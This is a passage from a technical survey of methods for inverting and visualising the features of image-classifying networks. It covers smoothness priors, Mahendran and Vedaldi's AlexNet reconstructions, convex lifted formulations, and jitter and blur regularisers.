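Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledge in a footnote to their 2016 paper that the norm they had earlier called TV is "actually the quadratic norm" when β = 2. This was also their default setting, so the best-known "total variation" inversions used a quadratic penalty rather than total variation. Their general description of the regulariser as encouraging piecewise-constant patches fits β = 1, but with β = 2 it encourages gradual change.

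A quadratic penalty has a simple interpretation in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. If a row of W pixels contains a wave with k cycles, the differences between neighbouring pixels form a wave of the same frequency. The squared amplitude of the new wave is 4 sin²(πk/W) times that of the original. The sum of squares over an image is proportional to the sum of the squared strengths of its waves, so if the image wraps around at its borders, the whole penalty becomes

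R_V(x) = (1/HW) Σ [4 sin²(πk/W) + 4 sin²(πl/H)] |X_{k,l}|².

X_{k,l} is the strength and position of the wave with k cycles across the image and l cycles down it. For broad waves, the factor in square brackets is close to the square of the frequency. The factor is 0.038 for a horizontal wave that repeats every 32 pixels and 0.152, about four times as much, for one that repeats every 16 pixels. The finest possible stripes, which alternate from pixel to pixel, have a factor of 4.

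Applying a Gaussian blur to the image after every step has almost the same effect as using the quadratic penalty. Baust and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. In the continuous case, the equivalence follows from the heat equation, because descending the gradient of the penalty spreads brightness the way heat spreads through a plate.

Baust and colleagues also compared total variation with filters that remove fine detail less abruptly than a Gaussian blur. They reconstructed 1,000 photographs from a deep convolutional layer of one network and counted how many of the reconstructions another network labeled correctly.

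| Prior | From VGG19, labelled by DenseNet121 | From DenseNet121, labelled by VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| Filter on each update | 43.5% | 4.5% |
| Filter on each update and on the image | 13.8% | 10.4% |

Filtering only the updates worked about as well as total variation. Filtering both the updates and the image greatly reduced accuracy for VGG19 but improved it for DenseNet121, so the best amount of smoothing depends on the network.

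### What differences between neighbours leave out

Like the L2 penalty, the β = 2 penalty assumes that images follow a Gaussian distribution. Under the L2 penalty every wave has the same expected power, but under the β = 2 penalty expected power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency. This makes it a realistic prior in one respect, because power in ordinary photographs falls at about the same rate on average, though individual pictures vary considerably. An image drawn at random from this prior would look like soft clouds.

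Clouds and photographs can have the same average spectrum because the spectrum ignores how the waves line up. An edge appears where many waves rise at the same place. Take a row of eight pixels that wraps around:

(1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

It has a rise and a fall, both perfectly sharp. Sliding its waves along the row, without changing their strengths, can give

(1.42, 0.77, 0.50, 0.23, −0.42, 0.23, 0.50, 0.77),

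which slopes down to a dip and back up. The quadratic penalty is 2 for both rows, since it depends only on the strengths of the waves. True total variation is 2 for the first row and 3.70 for the second. Moving from β = 1 to β = 2 therefore removed the spikes but also removed the preference for waves that line up into clean edges.

With either exponent, the penalty contains no information about the shape or arrangement of objects, because it is a sum of terms that each involve only a pixel and two of its neighbours. If an eye in a picture of a face is surrounded by evenly lit skin, moving it to an equally even part of the chin leaves the penalty unchanged. At β = 2, turning the whole picture upside down also leaves it unchanged. So if a layer's features don't determine where the parts of an object belong, the prior can't put them in the right places.

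The prior contributes no information about colour either, because it treats the three channels alike. Swapping the red and blue channels, for example, does not change the smoothness penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore argue that the large green areas in some of their deep reconstructions probably come from the networks.

They also tested whether the prior makes reconstructions statistically more natural by comparing histograms of the size of local brightness changes in 100 photographs and in their AlexNet inversions. A weak prior gave the closest match for shallow layers and a stronger one for intermediate layers, while the strength mattered little for the deepest. Like the prior, the histograms reflect how large the changes are but not where they occur, so a reconstruction with scrambled parts could score well.

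### Local minima and a method with a proof

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a well-behaved descent method cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Both priors are convex for β of 1 or more, but the feature loss generally is not.

One ReLU is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the image is a single pixel x, the feature is max(0, x), and the target is 1. The loss is

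(max(0, x) − 1)²,

which has its minimum at x = 1. For every negative x, however, the feature is 0 and the loss is exactly 1, so the gradient is zero. A search that starts at −0.5 never moves. A deep network contains many thousands of such units.

Mahendran and Vedaldi checked for this by running the search from 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs. For most settings, the feature error varied little between starts, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, so differences between those reconstructions are unlikely to come from some searches succeeding and others failing. All 24 searches could still have missed a better match. The error varied more at C = 1, the default from pool5 onwards, so the check is least reassuring for the fully connected layers.

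The method also has no proof of convergence. Wang and Benning (2023), in *A lifted Bregman formulation for the inversion of deep neural networks*, call it "purely empirical" and propose an alternative loss. For a single ReLU with input z and a target output y of zero or more, their loss is

B(y, z) = ½y² + ½max(0, z)² − yz.

If z is positive, the new loss equals half the ordinary squared error. If z is negative, it is ½y² − yz, which slopes down towards z = 0 instead of being flat. The gradient with respect to z is max(0, z) − y. In the one-pixel example, the gradient at −0.5 is −1, so the search moves up towards the right answer. The loss is convex in z, and adding true total variation keeps the whole problem convex for a one-layer network.

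For that case, Wang and Benning prove that the reconstruction approaches the pre-image with the lowest penalty as the error in the measured output shrinks to zero, provided that the weight of the prior shrinks at a suitable rate and the pre-image meets a technical condition. With ReLUs, the error in the reconstruction is at most proportional to the error in the output. The pre-image with the lowest penalty need not be the original image. In the two-pixel example, it would be the even grey. The proof measures the reconstruction's error by a Bregman distance, which for total variation can be zero between two images that have the same edges but different contrast.

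To handle several layers, the method treats the output of every hidden layer as an unknown, alongside the image. This is why Wang and Benning call it "lifted": the search takes place in a larger space. It minimises

Σ B(x_l, W_l x_{l−1} + b_l) + ρR(x₀),

where x₀ is the image, x_l is the output of layer l, W_l and b_l are that layer's weights and constants, and the last layer's output is the given code. Each term links only two neighbouring layers, so the objective is convex in any one unknown when the others stay fixed. It is not convex in all of them together, because B includes the product of one layer's output with the next. The proof therefore doesn't carry over. Inverting the layers one at a time would keep each problem convex, but the theory would then need a limit on the error at every hidden layer, which Wang and Benning consider unrealistic.

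Wang, Valavanis and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* that convergence for several layers was still an open question. They nevertheless tested the method on a three-layer network that compresses handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels into 392 numbers. They added noise to this code, used total variation with β = 1, and started from a blank image instead of random noise. The program alternated between updating the image and updating the hidden layers for up to 500 rounds. It recovered recognisable digits and found approximate inverses even when the network was only partly trained.

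The test was much easier than inverting AlexNet. The last of the three layers was fully connected, like fc6, but Wang and colleagues had trained the network with a decoder to preserve the image, whereas a classifier only needs to keep what determines the label. Handwritten digits also consist largely of flat areas with sharp borders, which suits total variation. As in the 2014 paper, Wang and colleagues chose the prior's weight by looking at the results. The extra unknowns take up a lot of memory, and they say that lifted methods have so far worked mainly on moderate-sized networks.

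## 2014 to 2016: what came back from each layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran their search on every stage of AlexNet. They recovered recognisable copies of the original photographs from the convolutional layers, though these were blurrier for deeper layers. The fully connected layers yielded only parts of the objects, often repeated and in the wrong places. Yet the codes of these scrambled images matched their targets about as well as the codes of the faithful images did, and the match was closest at fc8, the last layer.

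### Measuring the match

The test images were the first 100 photographs in the validation set of the 2012 ImageNet contest, none of which was in AlexNet's training data. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted all 20 stages for each photograph at three strengths of the smoothness penalty, which makes 6,000 searches. They reported the feature-space error as

‖Φ(x*) − Φ₀‖ / N,

where x* is the reconstruction and N is the average distance between the codes of two different photographs in the set.

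They divided by N because a raw distance means little by itself. A distance of 0.1 may be large in a layer that gives all photographs similar codes, and 100,000 may be small in a layer that spreads them far apart. An error of 100% means the reconstruction's code is as far from the target as the code of a typical unrelated photograph. In 2016 they divided by the size of the target code instead, so the percentages in the two papers are not comparable.

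Much of the 28.1% error in Mahendran and Vedaldi's test on HOG arose because HOG assigns each local change in brightness to just one of 18 directions. When they split each change between the two nearest directions, the error fell to 10.7%. SIFT, another hand-designed description, already splits changes this way, and its error was 10.9%.

Although these last two errors are almost equal, the SIFT reconstructions were much more detailed. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the difference to HOG's heavier contrast normalisation, which discards more of the image. Feature-space error is therefore a poor guide to how much of a photograph is recovered, even for simple features. The advantage over HOGgle also depends on the measure. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, found the two methods about equal in pixel-space error.

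### The errors in AlexNet

The table gives the average errors for eleven of the 20 stages. Bold marks the strength that Mahendran and Vedaldi chose for each stage. The second column compares the number of values in the code with the 154,587 values in the image.

| Layer | Code size relative to image | λ_V = 0.5 | λ_V = 5 | λ_V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 188% | **10.0%** | 20.2% | 40.8% |
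| pool1 | 45% | **21.9%** | 30.3% | 54.1% |
| conv2 | 121% | **12.4%** | 20.0% | 39.7% |
| pool2 | 28% | 15.5% | **18.2%** | 32.7% |
| conv3 | 42% | 14.5% | **14.4%** | 25.6% |
| conv4 | 42% | 14.9% | **13.3%** | 23.3% |
| conv5 | 28% | 12.6% | 15.4% | **25.7%** |
| pool5 | 6.0% | 16.6% | 15.5% | **19.0%** |
| fc6 | 2.6% | 12.4% | 14.2% | **18.6%** |
| fc7 | 2.6% | 12.8% | 15.4% | **17.1%** |
| fc8 | 0.6% | 5.3% | 5.9% | **8.5%** |

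At the chosen strengths, the error exceeds 20% at only four of the 20 stages. This surprised Mahendran and Vedaldi, who had expected a large trained network to be much harder to invert than HOG. In 2016 they found that a weak enough prior kept the error between 10% and 20% even at the deepest layers. They suggested that the network's non-linear steps are fairly benign, which might also explain why gradient descent can train such networks.

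The table also has evidence that the search did not always find the best image. At six of the 20 stages, including conv4 and pool5, the error was lower with λ_V = 5 than with λ_V = 0.5. If every search had reached the true minimum, giving the prior more weight could only have raised the feature loss or left it unchanged. At least some of the searches with the weakest prior must therefore have stopped too early or got stuck. At those stages the stronger prior seems to have made the search easier, as well as smoothing the images.

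### From near copies to scattered parts

Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the first few layers as essentially an invertible code of the image. The reconstructions get fuzzier through the five convolutional layers but remain faithful to the photograph. Even at conv5, they show the same particular object in its original position.

Starting at fc6, the reconstructions become arrangements of parts that are similar but not identical to those in the original. Some of these parts are still identifiable at fc8, even though its code has only 1,000 numbers. In their 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi call this unexpected because each number is a class score, yet the images still seem to contain some details of the particular photograph.

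One test image was an abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet class. Reconstructions from every layer's code still showed distinctive features of the pattern, so the parts that appear in deep reconstructions are unlikely to be just generic pictures of the class the network recognised.

Repeating the search from different noise shows which aspects of an image a code does not determine. For a photograph of a flamingo, the reconstructions from relu7 and fc8 contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Reconstructions from the deepest layers also had little detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi take this to mean that AlexNet keeps only a sketch of an object, which is enough to classify it.

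### The same break in two other networks

AlexNet's coarse first layer might have caused some of this, so in 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi compared AlexNet with two later networks from Oxford. VGG-M is similar to AlexNet but has more filters. Its first filters are 7 × 7 pixels instead of 11 × 11 and move two pixels at a time instead of four. VGG-VD-16 is much deeper, with 13 convolutional layers of 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time.

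Both networks gave sharper reconstructions than AlexNet. In VGG-VD-16 the loss of detail was also more gradual. The reconstructions from its last three convolutional layers resembled those from conv5 in the other two networks, although it has about three times as many layers in between. Fine details, such as the eyes and nose of a fox, also survived better. But reconstructions from the fully connected layers of both networks also contained rearranged parts, so AlexNet's coarse sampling can't be the main cause of the rearrangement.

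Four reconstructions of each test image from VGG-VD-16 show most precisely what goes wrong. In the later convolutional layers, the differences among them are mostly small, such as slightly different positions for a spoonbill's legs. At fc7, the reconstructions of the spoonbill and of a monkey contain several copies of the animal or its parts.

Parts of the image also change size in the reconstructions. The monkey's eye is about 20% larger than in the original, and the patches of an abstract painting are about 70% larger. This enlargement seems to be typical of VGG-VD-16. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that the network represents fine textures well enough to favour large, detailed objects.

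The reconstructions of the painting also keep its general appearance but lose its specific details. They all have about the right texture, but the corners are in different places each time, the edges differ in number and direction, and the patches have different colours.

The fully connected layers thus do not determine the position, number, size or exact appearance of the parts, though a viewer can often still tell what kind of part each one is. Colour also becomes unreliable. Large green areas appeared even in the reconstructions of ten photographs that Mahendran and Vedaldi chose for their lack of green patches. The green persisted when they weakened the prior, and it also appeared in reconstructions from a network trained to recognise places instead of objects.

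### Inverting part of a code

Another experiment tested how closely the convolutional features are tied to positions in the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept only the central 5 × 5 block of a layer's grid and ignored the rest of the code. The feature loss then compares only that block with its target:

‖(Φ(x) − Φ₀) ⊙ M‖² / ‖Φ₀ ⊙ M‖².

The mask M is 1 inside the central block of features and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Pixels that do not affect the block get no gradient from this loss, so the prior pulls them towards a flat background, and anything still visible must influence the block.

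The layer's geometry determines the maximum width of the visible area. At conv3, one feature depends on a patch 99 pixels wide, and neighbouring features are 16 pixels apart, so a row of five covers 99 + 4 × 16 = 163 pixels. At conv5, one feature depends on a patch 163 pixels wide, so a row of five covers 163 + 4 × 16 = 227 pixels, the full width of the image.

The reconstructions showed a clear central region, which in some layers was considerably smaller than the feature's patch, the part of the image that can affect it. Pixels near the edge of the patch often have little influence in practice. Convolutional features are therefore even more local than their patch widths alone would imply, which helps explain why objects stay in place up to conv5.

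Mahendran and Vedaldi also divided the code by channel. The channels in AlexNet's early layers form two groups that stay separate up to norm2. Reconstructions from one group contained mostly blurred colour and those from the other mostly edges and brightness, a difference nobody had designed into the network.

### Why the least faithful layer has the lowest error

The feature-space error at fc8 is 8.5%, the lowest of the table's bold entries, but the reconstructions from that layer are among the least like the original photographs. A low error can mean that the code places few constraints on the image, as when a uniform grey matched the two-pixel code perfectly.

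At fc8 the search adjusts 154,587 colour values to match only 1,000 numbers. A small change r in the image changes the code by approximately Jr, where J is a table of derivatives with 1,000 rows and 154,587 columns. At least 153,587 independent directions of change therefore leave the code the same, to a first approximation. The prior can smooth the image along all of these directions with almost no effect on the match, which is why the error at fc8 rises so little as the prior gets stronger.

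At conv1, by contrast, the code has 290,400 numbers, nearly twice as many as the image. The filters also overlap, so almost any visible change to the image alters many of these numbers. Smoothing the image therefore quickly worsens its match to the code, and an image that matches the code can differ only slightly from the original.

However, the size of a code is only a rough guide to its content. The code at conv2 has more numbers than the image, but the network computes all of them from the 69,984 numbers left after the first pooling step, so much of the code must be redundant.

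Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) measured this redundancy in *Readout Representation* by adding random noise to codes before inverting them. They used the codes of 64 photographs in VGG19, a close relative of VGG-VD-16, and measured distance as one minus the correlation, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no correlation. In the lower layers, noise could move a code by 0.7 while the reconstruction stayed within 0.1 of the original image. Layers with more features generally tolerated more noise, although this relationship weakened in the higher layers. They used an untrained network as the prior but found similar results without it.

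In these experiments, inverting many different codes gives the same image. In the fully connected layers, however, many different images produce nearly the same code.

The low error at fc8 may also come partly from dividing by N, the average distance between the codes of different photographs. With 1,000 classes, two photographs chosen at random usually show different things, and training pushes their class scores apart, which makes N large. A reconstruction with the right kinds of parts in the wrong places can be close to the target relative to N, because both get high scores for the same classes.

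### What the loss of the grid changes

The scrambling begins at fc6, and the main difference between that layer and pool5 is that fc6 no longer has a 6 × 6 grid. The number of values in the code can't explain the scrambling, because the code at pool5 is already down to 6% of the size of the image. The average error is also almost the same at the two layers, 19.0% at pool5 and 18.6% at fc6.

To see why the grid matters, suppose pool5 had only two cells, left and right, and a single channel that responds to beaks. A bird with its beak on the left gives the code (1, 0). If the search puts the beak on the right, the code is (0, 1), so the feature loss is high and the search can lower it by moving the beak to the left.

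Suppose that fc6 had a single feature, the sum of the two cells. The target is 1, and a beak on either side matches it. Two faint beaks, with the code (0.5, 0.5), match it too. If the response is proportional to contrast, the two faint beaks have half the quadratic smoothness penalty of one beak at full contrast, because halving a pattern's contrast divides its penalty by four. AlexNet's responses are not strictly proportional to contrast, but this lower penalty could still account for some of the repeated parts.

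A layer without a grid can still encode position. If fc6 also had a feature equal to the left cell minus the right cell, its code would be (1, 1) for a beak on the left and (1, −1) for a beak on the right. With 4,096 features, fc6 could hold many such comparisons. Whether it does depends on the weights it learned in training, and the exact position of a beak is of little use for classification.

### Matching without resembling

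When Mahendran and Vedaldi considerably weakened the prior for the last layers of AlexNet, the codes still matched very accurately, but the images bore "barely any resemblance to a natural image". Fine random patterns increasingly covered anything a person could recognise. At fc8 the average error is lowest with the weakest prior, so the images that are hardest to interpret can match the target code most closely.

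This extends the earlier results on fooling images, in which a meaningless image received a high score for one class. Here, an image with little resemblance to a photograph reproduces a photograph's scores for all 1,000 classes, within a small error. Mahendran and Vedaldi call such images "non-natural confounders".

The smooth images that the prior selects are easier to look at, but they don't show what the code represents any more accurately than the other images that match it.

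### Restarts, labels and 13 viewers

Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 comparison of random starts was least reassuring from pool5 onwards, so for those layers they relied on checking the labels instead.

Classification consistency is the share of reconstructions that the network assigns to the same class as the original photograph. It was used to test whether an error of 10% or 20% was small enough to preserve the image's "meaning" for the network. When the prior's strength was suited to each layer, consistency was above 0.8 in most cases. Shallow layers needed a weak prior to reach this level, while deep layers tolerated a much stronger one. Even the odd-looking reconstructions from deep layers generally kept their original labels.

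High consistency at the deepest layers is weak evidence, however, because the label is the class with the highest score at fc8. An image whose scores are all close to the target's will usually have the same top class, whatever it looks like. The check is more informative for a layer such as conv3, since a mismatch there could grow or shrink in later layers. In either case, a consistent label shows that the network responds similarly to both images, but it can't show that the reconstruction looks right, because AlexNet readily assigns labels to static.

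To test whether the prior makes reconstructions easier to interpret, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a study with 13 people unfamiliar with this line of research. They inverted 25 photographs from pool1, relu3, pool5 and fc8, using no prior, a weak prior (C = 100) or a strong one (C = 1). Each person saw two versions of the same reconstruction at a time and chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". Each person's first five votes were practice and did not count.

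At every layer, people preferred at least some regularisation to none, and for the deepest layers they much preferred the strong prior. These results support the choice of settings, but they are weak evidence of accuracy, because viewers compared two reconstructions with each other and did not have to name the object. They could easily have preferred a smooth picture with three beaks to a noisy picture with one.

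### Invariance or an uninformative prior

Mahendran and Vedaldi interpret the scrambling as a property of the network. In their view, the deepest layers are highly invariant to the arrangement of an object's parts, so the original photograph and a jumble of its parts have equivalent representations there. Convolutional layers are invariant only to small changes, such as a slightly different pose. The deepest layers' invariance suits a classifier, which should recognise a flamingo wherever it stands in the picture.

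Dosovitskiy and Brox dispute the strength of this invariance. They trained a second network to turn AlexNet's codes back into images, and even from fc8 it recovered blurry pictures with the right colours and objects in roughly the right positions. They conclude that high-level features are "much less invariant to color and pose than one might expect". They also argue that reconstruction from AlexNet's features needs a strong prior about natural images. If they are right, the code contains the layout, but the smoothness penalty is too uninformative a prior to recover it.

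The beak example shows how this could happen. Suppose the code has two features, the sum L + R and a much weaker difference, 0.05(L − R), where L and R are the strengths of the left and right beaks. The target for a single left beak is (1, 0.05). The search minimises the squared difference between the image's code and the target, plus a penalty of λ(L² + R²) that stands in for the image prior.

With λ = 0.1, the best solution is about L = 0.50 and R = 0.45, or two faint beaks of nearly equal strength. Its code closely matches the target, differing by only about 7% of the target's length. The target still contains the beak's position. Given that a photograph of one bird has one full-strength beak, the only candidates are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sign of the second feature determines which is correct.

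In this example, reducing λ to 0.0001 also recovers the single beak on the left. This doesn't work for AlexNet, because a weaker prior allows the fine patterns that make the images unrecognisable. Changing the strength of a smoothness penalty only replaces one problem with the other. Distinguishing a real loss of layout from a weakness of the prior requires either some information about what photographs look like or a network with fewer of these confounders.

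The two readings are partly compatible. If a scrambled image has a code close to the original's, that is direct evidence that the network barely distinguishes the two, and a better prior couldn't change that. But one such image doesn't show whether two ordinary photographs with different layouts also have nearly the same code, which is the kind of invariance that matters in a classifier's normal use.

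Researchers still run into the same ambiguity. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) reports that three searches, started from different noise, produced images that matched the target features about equally well but corresponded only weakly to the original image. Shu's alternative uses the network's responses to the original image throughout the reconstruction. This ties the result to that image, but the method no longer tests what someone could recover from the code alone.

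## From 2015: blurring, clipping, shifting and frequency penalties

From 2015 onwards, researchers tried many alternatives to the smoothness penalty. They blurred the image as it formed, deleted unimportant pixels, shifted the image at random and restricted its frequencies. They developed most of these methods for activation maximisation, but the methods can also be used for inversion. The images became sharper and less noisy, although parts of objects still appeared too often or in the wrong places. The main papers did not measure layout directly.

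### A rule in place of a penalty

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, worked with a network nearly identical to AlexNet. Instead of subtracting a penalty from the objective, they take a step up the gradient of a unit's activation a(x) and then apply an operator r that makes the image slightly more regular:

x ← r(x + η∇a(x)).

A penalty fits this form, because r can be a small step down the penalty's gradient. But r can also be a rule that does not follow the gradient of any penalty, such as setting the faintest half of the pixels to zero. With such a rule, the search may no longer minimise any single quantity, so there may be no final score for comparing two results.

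Yosinski and colleagues tried four operators. L2 decay, another form of the 2013 L2 penalty, multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Blurring takes more computation than the other operators, so the program can do it only every few steps.

The third operator removes faint pixels. Even after decay and blurring, nearly every pixel has some gradient, so the background fills with weak patterns that each raise the activation a little. The operator measures the length of each pixel's colour vector and sets pixels whose length is below a chosen percentile to zero, which represents the average colour at that position.

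The fourth operator removes pixels that contribute little to the activation, whether they are faint or bright. The exact contribution of a pixel is the change in activation when that pixel becomes zero, but computing it would take a forward pass for each of the 51,529 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues estimate all the contributions from one backward pass:

contribution ≈ |Σ x_c · ∂a/∂x_c|,

where the sum runs over the three colour channels. Suppose a pixel's red value is 10 with a derivative of 0.2, its green value is −5 with a derivative of 0.3, and its blue value is 0. The sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so deleting the pixel would lower the activation by about 0.5.

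Each operator helped when used alone, but some made the search fail or the image harder to interpret if they were too strong. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting images and kept four combinations.

| Setting | L2 decay | Blur width (pixels) | Blur every | Clipped by norm | Clipped by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 steps | 50% | 0 |
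| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | – | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 steps | 0 | 90% |

They considered setting 3 the best and used it for most of their published images. It has no clipping and very little decay, so it is almost a pure blur and close to the quadratic penalty Mahendran and Vedaldi had already used. The other settings gave different views of the same unit. For example, setting 1 left a sparse set of important regions, and setting 2 brought out fine detail.

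The settings were chosen by taste, and so were many of the images shown. For most classes, Yosinski and colleagues picked four interpretable results, and they also hand-picked the examples from the hidden layers. However, they published one unselected image for every filter in the five convolutional layers. They report that a viewer can nearly always guess the class from a set of the images, but they did not test this on viewers. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi showed the first few filters of each layer to avoid hand-picking. Some of the patterns resembled objects or parts, but it was difficult to give them a clear meaning.

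Yosinski and colleagues suggest that earlier class images looked unrealistic because the priors were too weak. On this view, a classifier's weights encode a jaguar's four legs to some extent, as well as its spots. They cite images of beetles with structures more than 100 pixels long as evidence. However, a single conv5 feature in AlexNet can respond to a patch 163 pixels wide, so the convolutional layers could have produced these structures without the fully connected ones. The differences between random starts also grew sharply from conv5 to fc6, the same point at which inversions begin to scramble.

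### Why gradients favour fine detail

Without a prior, the search fills images with fine patterns. Yosinski and colleagues offer a hypothesis based on AlexNet's first layer, where some filters respond to broad edges and others to fine ones. Photographs contain more energy at low frequencies, so the broad filters usually respond more strongly. The five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five highest-frequency filters. These averages cover the ImageNet validation photographs, all grid positions and four separately trained networks.

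Suppose a unit in the second layer combines one broad filter with one fine filter. For both to influence the unit equally, the weight on the fine filter must be about 17 times as large. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so the fine filter receives a gradient about 17 times as strong. The search therefore changes fine detail much faster than broad shapes.

Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative. They inferred the larger weights from the activations and did not report measuring them. They also assume that a filter's average activation fairly summarizes its behavior, which they say agrees with their observations but needs more study. In higher layers, most channels have similar averages and only a few have unusually high or low ones. The same effect might exaggerate rare features there instead of fine detail.

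Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, propose a different cause, though they say the patterns are not fully understood. When a filter or pooling step moves several pixels at a time, the backward pass produces a checkerboard of strong and weak gradients. AlexNet's first layer, whose 11-pixel filters move four pixels at a time, shows how this can happen. Along one dimension, three filter positions cover each of three neighbouring pixels, two cover the fourth, and the pattern repeats. In two dimensions, a pixel away from the border receives gradient from nine, six or four filter positions, depending only on where it lies in the grid. Both causes could operate at once.

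### How a blur compares with the quadratic penalty

Blurring and the quadratic penalty are nearly equivalent, and the table shows where they differ. Each percentage is the share of a horizontal wave that remains after smoothing. The first column of percentages is for one blur with a width of 1 pixel, as in setting 3. The next is for four small gradient steps on the quadratic penalty, with a total strength chosen to match the blur for very broad waves. The last is for an equally strong Sobolev filter, a type of filter that Baust and colleagues used in their comparison of priors.

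| Wave repeats every | Gaussian blur | Quadratic penalty | Sobolev filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 74% | 77% |
| 4 pixels | 29% | 32% | 50% |
| 2 pixels | 0.7% | 6% | 33% |

The blur and the penalty differ noticeably only for the finest stripes. The blur is also safer at high strength. A single gradient step large enough to replace all four would multiply the finest stripes by −1, reversing them instead of removing them. A blur never overshoots this way, which is why Baust and colleagues recommend filtering as a stable way to apply the penalty.

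The program can blur the whole image at each step or only the latest change to it. Blurring the whole image blurs earlier changes again each time, so only detail that the gradient keeps restoring can survive. If the program blurs only the latest change, it blurs each change once, so fine detail can slowly build up.

Baust and colleagues compared these options by maximising the "king crab" score in VGG19. Filtering only the updates produced only fine detail. Filtering the image produced both coarse and fine structures, including people in the background holding the crab. The Sobolev filter produced crisper details than the Gaussian. Baust and colleagues compared the images visually and did not measure whether the parts were in plausible positions.

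### Random shifts

In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images of classes, starting from noise. They found that the search worked badly without a prior, but worked when they required the image to have statistics like those of photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Their images of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit Mordvintsev and colleagues with the idea of random shifts, known as jitter, as do Olah and colleagues, though the post does not describe it.

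In their 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi add jitter to the feature loss:

E(x) = R_α(x) + R_V(x) + C × average over τ of ℓ(Φ(jitter(x; τ)), Φ₀).

Here ℓ is the feature loss for inversion, or the negative activation for activation maximisation. The shift τ has horizontal and vertical components, each a random integer from 0 to T − 1. Jitter moves the image by τ and crops it. The program draws a new τ at every step instead of computing the average directly, so the averaging happens over the course of the search.

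T is about a quarter of the layer's stride, the distance in pixels between neighbouring features. In AlexNet, features from pool2 to conv5 are 16 pixels apart, so shifts go up to 3 pixels. From pool5 onwards the stride is 32 and shifts go up to 7 pixels. For inversion, Mahendran and Vedaldi turned jitter off at the end and ran another 50 steps at a tenth of the step size, which slightly reduced the error without visibly changing the result.

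Random shifts counteract the uneven gradients caused by subsampling. In AlexNet's first layer, the number of filter positions covering successive pixels in a row repeats the pattern 3, 3, 3, 2. Random shifts of 0 to 3 pixels put every pixel at each place in the pattern equally often, so each pixel is covered by 2.75 filter positions on average.

Jitter also penalises patterns that depend on exact alignment. Stripes that alternate every pixel reverse when shifted by one pixel, so a filter that responds strongly to them in one position responds negatively in the next. The same shift hardly changes a wave that repeats every 32 pixels. For a unit that computes a weighted sum of pixels, averaging its response over shifts is the same as blurring the image first. In a deep network the effect is more complicated, because sharp edges can remain if the features respond to them at every shift.

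Mahendran and Vedaldi report that jitter generally makes images crisper, especially in activation maximisation. For AlexNet's "tree frog" class, it produced larger and sharper structures. But jitter shifts the whole picture at once, so a frog's eye that is next to its foot stays next to it. Jitter therefore doesn't directly encourage the correct arrangement of parts.

### Class images under the smoothness penalty

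Mahendran and Vedaldi also repeated the 2013 class images with their full prior, including jitter. To maximise one component of the code, they replace the feature loss with

−Φ(x)_i / Z,

where i is the chosen unit. The constant Z depends on the unit's highest activation on the ImageNet validation photographs and on the size of its patch. It is needed because different networks have very different ranges of activation.

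For fc8, Mahendran and Vedaldi could easily identify several parts or even whole copies of the target object in every image, but the images were "fragmented and scrambled", much like inversions from the fully connected layers. VGG-M again gave sharper pictures than AlexNet. VGG-VD-16's pictures again tended to show large objects, with clear feather patterns on birds and rough skin on frogs. The colours were more washed out, which they attribute to the network's lack of normalisation layers.

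They think the scrambling shows that the networks are highly invariant to pose and partial occlusion. The evidence is weaker here than for inversion because, as with the 2013 class images, the repetition may come from the search. The search maximizes a class score instead of matching a target, so it doesn't penalize an extra beak for raising the score too far.

Starting the search from something other than noise can give it a layout. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched the training photographs for varied examples of what a unit responds to and used them as starting points. Olah and colleagues say this approach had limited success in producing diverse images. For inversion, it would also make the result harder to interpret, because any layout in the reconstruction might come from the starting image instead of the code.

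### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Olah and colleagues arrange priors on a scale from searching with no prior, which produces adversarial patterns, to searching through real photographs. Frequency penalties such as total variation and blurring, random transformations such as jitter, and priors learned from photographs fall in between. Stronger priors give more realistic images but make it harder to tell what came from the network.

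Their own main contribution is to change the variables of the search. The program describes the image by the strengths and positions of its waves, z, instead of by its pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w · z).

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together to make an image. The weights w are larger for broad waves, so that typical photographs have about equal energy in every component of z. The program also replaces red, green and blue with three combinations of them that are uncorrelated in the training photographs.

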